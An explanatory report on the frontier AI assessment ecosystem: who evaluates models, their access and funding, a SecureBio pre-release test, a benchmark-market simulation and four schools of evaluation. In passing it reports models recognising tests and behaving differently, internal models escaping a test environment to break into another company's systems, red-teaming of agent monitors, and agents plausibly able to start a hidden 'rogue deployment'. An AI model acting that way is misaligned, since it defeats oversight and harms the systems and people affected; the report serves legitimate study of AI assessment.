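# Who assesses frontier AI models, and why they disagree

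## What does it mean to assess a foundation model?

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Well-known families include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Producing a foundation model takes a great deal of data and computing power, and hundreds of other products may then run on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is more exact and counts a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best.

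Assessing a foundation model means examining, in a structured way, the model itself, its safeguards, or the practices of its developer, the company or group that trained it. Developers assess their own models, and government institutes, academics, nonprofit groups and commercial firms assess them too. Lawmakers have begun to rely on the results. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

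### A product with no single use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) explains why foundation models are harder to assess than paracetamol tablets. The tablets are identical, with a known purpose and known risks, and a regulator can test them against both. Nobody could list all the uses of a foundation model in advance. One company might build a tutoring service on a model while another lets the same model edit its accounts, and a fault in one product may be absent from the other. But if the fault lies in the underlying model, every product that depends on it may fail together.

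Assessors also have little theory for predicting how a foundation model will behave in conditions they haven't tested. An aerospace engineer can make such predictions from a limited number of tests because the physics is well understood. With a foundation model, a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, and the training data is too large for any person to read. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) therefore wrote in 2024 that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'".

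Another difficulty, which has no parallel in medicine, is that models can often detect a test, according to evidence Bommasani and colleagues cited in 2025. By February 2026, some models could tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the *International AI Safety Report*. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

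### Measuring, testing and judging

Measurement means assigning a number or category to something to describe one of its attributes, and evaluation means interpreting that result in context. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from metrology, the science of measurement. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their subject. The 94% is a measurement, but deciding whether a novice could do something dangerous with o3 that they could not do with a search engine requires evaluation, because the percentage alone does not answer that question. In everyday use, people in the field call both the tests and their interpretation "evaluation". They use "verification" for checking one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used.

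A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a developer might give its new model and two rivals the same 500 physics problems and rank them by the share they get right. Much of the appeal of benchmarks is that they are cheap to repeat. But they can become less useful over time, because a high score means little if the questions were in the training data and the model has in effect already seen the exam. Most benchmarks for generative AI also consist of single questions and answers. Schwartz and colleagues argue that such tests suit questions about a system's immediate output, but that finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires studying people at work.

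Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the outcome depends on the attackers' skill and how much time they had.

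An audit is an examination that ends in a judgement of whether a stated standard is met. An auditor might check, for example, whether a developer ran every test promised in its safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The choice of standard can decide the verdict, even for a product with a single use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives, the people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score carried the same likelihood of reoffending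 in each group. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness.

Assurance is the wider practice of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and audits are one part of it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against its actual dealings and assurance also covers the processes that produced those statements. They tried out their procedure on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible for the tool, graded each stage of the work against good practice, and wrote a report with recommendations.

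Assessments also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for frontier developers, ranging from audits that still take much of the company's information on trust to audits thorough enough to rule out significant deception. They concede that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

### First, second and third parties

The same test carries different weight depending on who runs it. In a first-party assessment, a developer examines its own model. In a second-party assessment, contractors hired by the developer examine it. In a third-party assessment, the examiners are independent of the developer.

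Bommasani and colleagues, who use this division, see three strengths in third parties. Thousands of people are willing to probe a model for risks, far more than any company could employ or contract. Their disciplines, institutions and backgrounds are more varied than those of a developer's staff, so they notice harms the staff overlook. They also have less reason to soften a finding, because they have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

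A crowd of testers is large and varied, but it normally sees only what any customer sees. A developer's own staff can examine the training data and the model's internals, but their employer profits from a good result. Outsiders may not even have permission to test a model, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testers would not face bans or lawsuits.

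Organizations use the three labels differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts firms that test a model on a developer's behalf as third parties, while under the California division they are second parties. A reader who sees "third-party evaluation" in a company's announcement therefore still has to find out who hired the evaluator.

### One model from training to update

Take an illustrative model called Heron. The model and its developer are invented, but the laws and precedents around them are real.

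Assessment can start before Heron exists, with a check of the training data for bias or illegal material. The result could change what goes into the data. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Its staff test them, but outsiders rarely can. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessors, who come from outside but work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. A bad result at this stage could lead the developer to repair a training task that rewards cheating, or to stop the run. The review has to be quick because behaviour that nobody reviews in time can become part of the finished model.

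Next, before the public has heard of Heron, the developer puts it to work inside the company, where it writes code, runs experiments and helps to monitor other models. Harm is already possible at this stage. In 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. An assessment at this point could affect which tools and passwords Heron may use and how tightly the developer isolates it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer may carry out that assessment entirely on its own.

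Before releasing Heron, the developer runs its full set of tests and may offer a near-final version to contractors, nonprofit evaluators and a government testing institute such as the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, CAISI. Most of these outside testers will send the model inputs over an online connection and study its outputs. The developer must then decide whether to release Heron, and if so when, to whom and with which safeguards. Accounts differ on how often test results affect that decision. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in 2024 said that evaluations did not always change company practice or release decisions. The two accounts are compatible, because fixing a flaw is much easier for a developer than calling off a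 launch.

Six months after release, the developer gives Heron a web browser and loosens a filter that had annoyed customers. The model is unchanged, but people can now do things with it that no assessor tested. A customer also fine-tunes it, training it further on the customer's own data, which can override built-in safety features. Anyone with an account can look for faults, including academics, journalists and ordinary users, and an auditor may come once a year. Their findings could lead the developer to withdraw the browser or patch the filter, or lead a customer to stop using Heron. Fixes usually have to be quick, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that this rules out retraining the whole model. Outside assessment is most limited at this stage. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, it consisted of one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems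 without giving assessors renewed access.

### The model, the system and the company

Heron's history involves assessments of three different things. The model is the trained network itself, with its abilities and tendencies. The system is the model plus everything the developer has built around it, including standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and monitoring. The company's practices include who may approve a release, how well the developer guards the model against theft, and whether it follows its safety framework.

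A sound finding about one of these can mislead about another. Brundage and colleagues call applying it to the wrong one an abstraction error. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage as part of an agent, a program that chains many actions over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. An assessor may also examine the flagship product without learning of a variant with weaker safeguards that the developer supplies to a few customers. And if the public service is well defended but the model's files are not, a thief can copy Heron and run it without filters.

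An assessor can evaluate a company without testing any of its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the rules that developers have published for themselves. One developer wrote that it typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, but it scored 0% on evaluation frequency because its framework set no interval, either in time or in growth of computing power. The score measures the written commitment, so a developer that tests every week could get the same score as one that hardly ever tests.

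Brundage and colleagues conclude that assessing the company as a whole is the best basis for a confident judgement. The Hugging Face break-in supports this conclusion, since the models involved were internal and an assessment of OpenAI's public products would not have covered how the company contained them. But assessing a whole company requires the most access and labour, and some of the paper's many contributors work for bodies that carry out such assessments. Assessors would also still need to test the model, because good governance on paper cannot show what Heron can do.

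### Access, money and action

The value of an assessment depends on who grants access, who pays and who acts on the findings, whatever the assessor examines. Developers largely control access to anything non-public. According to Brundage and colleagues, they typically grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers sometimes fund the work too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want it to be clear, for every outside evaluation before release, whether the developer paid the evaluator and whether the evaluator is free to disclose the findings. An academic who finds a fault in Heron can publish it, and a government testing institute can report it but usually can't punish anyone. The decision to hold Heron back stays mostly with the company that wants to sell it.

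## Who assesses frontier models, and what does each group need from the results?

The company that sells a model, the officials who regulate it and the researchers who study it may all read the same test results, but they have different decisions to make. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties, sorts the reasons for assessing AI into four goals:

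- Inform: find out what a system is like, which risks it poses and how large they are.
- Evaluate: judge whether the system, its safeguards or its developer's practices are good enough, for example against a threshold or a legal requirement, and prompt repairs where they are not.
- Communicate: make the findings clear to people outside, such as customers, legislators or other researchers.
- Change: give somebody a reason to act differently, through public pressure, lost sales or evidence that a regulator can use.

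Nearly all of this assumes that somebody will reduce the risks an assessment finds, but people disagree about why anybody would. Bogen thinks commercial developers probably see assessment as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while public-interest advocates hope it will help regulators enforce the law.

### Developers

A developer tests its models first and with the most access. It funds this testing from the same revenue and investment that fund training. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developers use the findings of biological evaluations when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their deployment plans.

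Much of what the public sees of this work is in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026, discusses biology on pages 7 to 22. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out some tests he had not seen before. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics. The results were unpublished, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Given the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, the model had to estimate the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy separately from its novelty. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory,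 so their purpose is mainly to inform.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports for the news site Axios that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of developers' efforts to market new models, including their results on coding benchmarks and maths tests. A good score on such a test helps to sell a model even if it has no bearing on safety.

Developers can't see inside their rivals' unreleased models, and they can miss faults in their own systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported in October 2026 on three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new weaknesses.

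### Regulators and government testing institutes

Regulators, unlike most testing institutes, can penalize a company. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. The publicly funded office decides whether companies have met their legal duties. It therefore needs evidence that bears on a specific requirement and will survive a legal challenge from the company, not just a general warning that models are becoming more dangerous.

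The AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside groups. METR has a contract to advise it on how to assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, belongs to a consortium that is developing biological tests for the European Commission. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, write new ones for threats that those tests miss, and measure how well human experts do on the same questions. Officials need the expert scores for comparison, because a score of 60% means little unless they know what a trained virologist would get.

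The two best-known testing institutes are the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. Their governments pay for them. They test models, often before release, and report what they find to the developer, to their own governments and sometimes to the public. They hope to influence the developer's safeguards and their governments' view of the risks. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes" and works on common testing methods. Its ten members also include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU.

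An institute that relies on voluntary access can't test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. This dependence is in line with White House policy. Curi reports that the administration prefers the industry to police itself, under a framework that is also voluntary. An official told her that companies that find the situation so dire "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". On that view, CAISI's findings are mostly advice to the companies.

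The public and nonprofit parts of the field overlap. The UK institute is a partner of METR and also one of its funders.

### Academics

Academics often ask whether a test measures what people think it measures. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent years in biodefence, read the GPT-6.2 card. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk, a gap that matters to anyone who bases policy on the scores.

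Universities, public agencies and foundations pay for most academic work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and the University of British Columbia, acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, among others. Schmidt Sciences also funds METR.

Academics usually produce papers or benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM, which scores many models on several measures under standard conditions. They seldom try to influence a particular launch. They have more effect on which tests other people choose and how much those people trust the results.

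Academics can comment quickly, as Turner did four days after GPT-6.2 came out, but he was working from what OpenAI had chosen to publish. He could describe Bio-Probe, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it without the unpublished results. Academics also can't see how a developer divides its research budget, so it's hard for them to tell whether a benchmark has changed what the company works on.

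### Nonprofit evaluators

METR studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It wants to give the public, governments and companies early warning, backed by evidence, before they make catastrophic mistakes. It gives informing and communicating the most weight of the four goals, but it also works with developers on specific safeguards.

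Donations provide nearly all of METR's income, and the contract with the European AI Office provides a small part. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, a new scale for the organization. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organization RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it would otherwise have to buy.

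In 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and gave written testimony to the US Senate. It also publishes measurements that are not tied to any one launch. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at tasks that could speed up AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

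Measurements of public models leave out the stronger models that developers keep for internal use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR could do this only at companies that agreed to take part, and none of the four was Chinese.

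Transluce, another nonprofit, studies the behaviour of AI systems, investigates incidents and offers a tool called Docent for analysing what agents have done. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot inside OpenAI that Transluce agreed to in November 2026. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). OpenAI may therefore learn more about what to measure next than the public learns about any one model.

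SecureBio works in a narrower field than either and produces both tests and reports on new models. Its best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam on which o3 outperformed most expert virologists. *Latest from the FMF* records that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers set up, supported the test's development through the AI Safety Fund. Developers have thus helped pay for a test that outsiders use to examine their models, which raises a question about independence but has also given regulators a test they can use.

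### Commercial firms

Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, operated until January 2026 under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that provides a legal home for other projects. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026).

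Apollo has raised money from investors and is building products to monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo created a "mission seat" on its three-person board for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. It plans to add a second mission seat if the board grows to six.

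METR accepts no money from the companies it assesses, while Apollo generally asks to be paid the market rate, arguing that a mature industry should pay its evaluators fairly. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it won't accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants or investments from organizations whose systems it evaluates.

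Its work informs developers' decisions about safety, but results from testing a finished model arrive late for those decisions. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Goodfire is a startup, backed in part by Anthropic, whose technology aims to explain why models behave as they do. OpenAI has explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce. Two of the four are companies with investors.

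Other firms work for the people who buy or use AI. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations test only performance. They don't measure how often a model writes code with security holes, or how much its answers vary with the prompt. A client that plans to use a model in its own software would want to know both. Accenture, a much larger consultancy, also advises companies adopting AI.

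Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish comparisons that help customers choose between models, and Artificial Analysis compares speed and price as well as ability. Irregular works more closely with the frontier developers and tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Firms that test through a public service have roughly the same access as any customer, while a contracted firm sees what its client has agreed to show it.

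The boundaries between these groups have become a political issue in the United States. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reports, and critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Who counts as a credible third party there is still undecided.

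### One report and its readers

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the model's release, and describes its testing in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, so any refusals came only from the model's own training.

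In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations from OpenAI on 6 November. The new variant refused every request, again with the classifiers off.

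This finding was very useful to OpenAI's safety staff because it was specific, pointed to one layer of protection, and arrived while they could still fix the problem. In Bogen's terms, it served the goal of evaluating by showing that a safeguard was inadequate, and a repair followed.

A regulator would have found the result much harder to use. The variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so the weakness was in a backup layer, and the result gave no sign that the public product had failed. The backup still matters, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may disable them for trusted users. But a regulator could act on the weakness only if a rule required a second layer.

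Legislators might turn instead to the virology test, where the model scored about 61% and the expert baseline was 21.6%. That comparison is easy to misread because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, and the figure comes from a variant with the classifiers off. The score measures what the model knows, and a member of the public may get far less help from the product. The report is almost useless to a hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors, since it doesn't cover how the model performs with patients' records. Academics can examine SecureBio's methods in the full technical report, but they can't repeat the tests on variants that OpenAI never released.

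The timing of results also matters. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before the launch and published its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch. Until then, outsiders had to debate the release without the summary.

The mismatch can start with the design of the test, as in Bogen's example of red teaming. An exercise to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything, whereas an exercise to check a known safeguard may need a few specialists following a fixed protocol. A company that runs the second kind and announces that it found no new harms has learned little about harms it wasn't looking for. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide before testing which results would be concerning. That would make SecureBio's figures easier for a regulator to use, but the hospital would still need a different test.

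### How a score travels

The groups that read the results also react to them, and their reactions affect what developers build next. Dave and colleagues map this process with six types of actor.

| Actor | What it sees | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers (developers) | Their own user data, red-team results and sales; rivals' public performance, news and policy | Change how they train models and which ones they release |
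| Evaluation providers | The models they score, and public information | Design benchmarks, publish scores and retire old tests |
| Consumers | Leaderboards, news and their own experience | Adopt a model, stay with it or switch |
| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news | Require tests or disclosure, or issue voluntary guidance |
| Funders | Scores, adoption, media sentiment and past incidents | Decide which companies get capital |
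| Media | Scores, market changes, incidents and regulators' actions | Choose what to cover |

The shortest feedback loop runs between developers and evaluators. A developer sees its score, trains the next model to do better on that benchmark, and gets a new score. This helps everyone if the benchmark matches what people need, but otherwise the developer may work on the wrong abilities.

Customers can't easily check a model's abilities themselves, so a high score attracts them. It also attracts investors. Money from both groups pays for more research, which helps the company score well again. Investors who back the top scorer can therefore help bring about the success they expected.

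Regulators often get involved after something goes wrong. A serious incident leads to news coverage, which may lead to an investigation and new safety spending. Regulators do not directly observe a model's true abilities or its customers' satisfaction, so they may act late or miss a problem that nobody has reported.

The map includes investors, customers and the media, which a list of assessors leaves out. But it puts academic groups, independent labs and auditors in one category, although METR, Booz Allen and a university laboratory differ in income, access and purpose.

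### A simulated market for AI models

Dave and colleagues turned the map into a computer simulation with six fictional developers, one evaluator, one media actor, one regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month.

Each developer's model has six true abilities, each a number between 0 and 1: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools over many steps). Each benchmark gives every ability a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To get a model's expected score, the simulation multiplies each ability by its weight and adds the results. It calculates consumers' satisfaction the same way, using weights that reflect what they need. None of the actors can see the true abilities or the benchmarks' exact weights.

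Orion Labs is a fictional developer in the simulation that resembles OpenAI. With its starting abilities, its model's expected score on a benchmark called Clinical Reasoning, which gives knowledge a weight of 0.65, is about 0.49. Hospitals in the simulation care most about safety, and their satisfaction with the same model is about 0.45. The difference of 0.04 is a simplified example of what the researchers call the score–satisfaction gap. They calculate the gap by averaging over all the consumer groups, giving the most weight to those whose needs resemble the benchmark.

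Each month goes as follows:

1. Every developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work, and its model improves accordingly. When it chooses which abilities to research, what it thinks the benchmarks reward counts for 80% and its impression of what customers want for 20%.
2. The evaluator scores the models and publishes a leaderboard. Published scores can rise but never fall.
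3. Each developer compares its scores with what it expected and revises its guess about the benchmarks' weights.
4. The simulation generates incidents at random, and the media actor covers the month's events.
5. Consumers stay or switch, the regulator may intervene, and funders hand out money. The money and any penalties reach developers the following month.

In some runs, language models play the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders, while in others fixed rules make those decisions. Consumers always follow fixed rules. In one run with language models, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, and the regulator commissioned an audit of the developer five months later.

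The researchers used the simulation to study private benchmarks, whose questions the evaluator holds back so that developers can't train on them. They shifted each benchmark's weights slightly to represent the difference between public and private questions, then compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private.

When language models made the decisions, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, in all ten runs. With fixed rules instead, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks. As a control, the researchers kept the weights unchanged and altered only how the scores were reported. The gap on each benchmark then widened in 40% to 70% of runs. Because the consistent pattern disappeared, the shift in weights was probably its cause.

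Clinical Reasoning shows how this happens. The 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the simulated developers become better at reasoning. The private version of Clinical Reasoning shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning. If a model has 0.8 for reasoning and 0.6 for knowledge, shifting a tenth of the total weight raises its score by 0.02 without improving the model or making its users happier.

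Most of the effect therefore comes from rescoring the same models with the private weights, which accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap in the fixed-rule runs. The simulated history still mattered, because the researchers got the direction wrong on three benchmarks when they repeated the calculation with the developers' starting abilities. The pattern appeared only after developers had spent months improving at what the benchmarks rewarded.

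The result depends heavily on choices the researchers made by hand, including the benchmarks' weights and how privacy would shift them. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in any fixed-rule run. When they measured satisfaction only among consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides.

Dave and colleagues say that the simulation generates hypotheses and does not predict what any real market will do. The hypothesis here is that a private benchmark can make scores more misleading if its hidden questions give extra credit for skills that developers have already concentrated on. They did not check whether any real benchmark does this. An evaluator could begin to check by comparing the skills that its public and private questions reward. The simulation also leaves out the tests that developers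 run internally before deciding whether to deploy a model, so it provides no evidence about how a change in public benchmarks would affect those decisions.

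## Why do assessors measure different things?

Two assessors with the same access to the same model can still report very different numbers, because they come from different disciplines and ask different questions. Gruetzemacher, Kumar and Kilian (2024), in *Envisioning a Healthy and Thriving Ecosystem for Assessment of Foundation Models*, sort the field into four schools of thought:

- The aggregate benchmark school averages scores over fixed sets of tasks.
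- The "evals" school looks for extreme capabilities, especially dangerous ones.
- The TEVV school (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) checks systems against requirements.
- The cognitive school draws on psychology, and especially on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. It tries to estimate the abilities behind a score.

They expect all four to be useful, but they think the divergence makes it harder to coordinate and to agree on standards.

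Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to reconcile two sets of books that disagree. The model succeeds with probability 0.2 on each try, regardless of how earlier tries went. If one assessor from each of the four schools studied the model without making a mistake, the firm would get four different answers.

### Aggregate benchmarks

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which competing research groups worked on the same problem and used the same metric. If the test conditions stay constant, any difference in the results should come from the systems. The evaluator therefore gives every model the same tasks, usually marks the answers against a key, and reports an average. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, is a well-known example.

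The model succeeds in 20% of its tries at the accounting task, so its benchmark result is 20%. If a rival model gets 30%, the firm knows which of the two to prefer, but it doesn't yet know whether either is good enough to use.

Average scores are easy to compare, but they predict single cases poorly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure doesn't help predict which questions the model will get right, even if one is very easy and another very hard. It is also a poor guide to the model's scores on other maths benchmarks.

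It can also be unclear which questions an average covers. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST published statistical methods for benchmarks and demonstrated them on results from 22 frontier models. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions someone could have written. One model can be clearly better than another on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to rank them on the larger set. A buyer nearly always cares about the larger set, because the benchmark won't include the firm's books.

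### Evals of extreme capabilities

In this school, an "eval" is a search for the most extreme thing a model can do. Burden and colleagues say the approach developed largely in response to the risks of large language models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate it with METR, Apollo Research and developers such as Anthropic and Google. Evaluators may design tasks around a particular danger, such as a model copying itself to other computers. They may also red-team the model, adjusting their attacks to its answers. There is usually no answer key, so people judge the results.

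An evaluator who wanted to know whether the model could do the accounting task at all might give it ten tries and look for one success. All ten would fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. That chance depends heavily on the number of tries, since five would give 67% and twenty almost 99%.

Whether 89% is a sensible figure depends on how easily the user can tell which try succeeded. A hacker can often see at once whether a break-in worked, so nine failures matter little. A junior accountant who can't tell the correct reconciliation from nine wrong ones gains almost nothing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition the model can't do the task, even though it will probably succeed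 at least once in ten tries.

The calculation also depends on the tries being independent. A second model might always solve the same fifth of the reconciliation tasks and always fail the rest. It would also score 20% on a benchmark, but it would still score 20% with ten tries at each task. NIST found a milder version of this difference in real data. The models it tested averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic questions. They answered each penguin question more consistently from one try to the next, so extra tries should help less there than on the logic questions.

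This school's great strength is that it finds specific failures that a developer can fix. For example, SecureBio recently found a weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI repaired it before the launch. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Even the accounting model would fail all ten tries in about one test out of nine, which might wrongly suggest that it can't do the task.

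### TEVV

The TEVV school grew out of engineering. Burden and colleagues connect it with formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, and they found it mostly in fields such as autonomous driving. Its best-known representative is NIST, whose *Outline* (2025) proposes a structure for an international standard. The *Outline* treats testing, verification and validation as parts of evaluation. Testing means measuring something by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

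The accounting firm might require a correct reconciliation in at least 95% of cases. The model fails this requirement, and an assessor would find out quickly, because its chance of three successes in a row is 0.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that a good model meets the requirement takes much longer. The assessor would need 59 tries without an error, because a model that was right exactly 95% of the time would manage that less than 5% of the time. The firm could also let its weak model try 14 times, which would raise the chance of at least one success above 95%, but that would help only if the firm could reliably identify the correct answer.

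In comments on a NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but not enough. They scored 14 frontier models on twelve measures of reliability drawn from safety-critical engineering, using more than 500 benchmark runs. They call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, but the results are consistent with field reports that AI agents do worse in real use than expected from their benchmark scores.

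A TEVV result is useful to a buyer because it concerns the buyer's own requirement, but this also makes TEVV hard to apply to a foundation model before anyone has chosen a use for it. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the use and its context. The developer may not know what the accounting firm will do with the model, and the firm can't see how the developer built it. NIST also considers formal proof "not generally achievable" for large models. Burden and colleagues found few TEVV papers at recent AI conferences.

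NIST has responded by making the method more flexible. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST announced in August, sets out four stages in which an organization turns its own objectives into a series of test "events". NIST has also tried a broader assessment of language models in a pilot called ARIA. The pilot combines tests of the model with red teaming and field tests in which people use the system in realistic scenarios, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

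### The cognitive school

Psychometricians have long had to compare people who sat different exams. Raw marks won't do, because one exam may be harder, so they estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty separately. In the simplest version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

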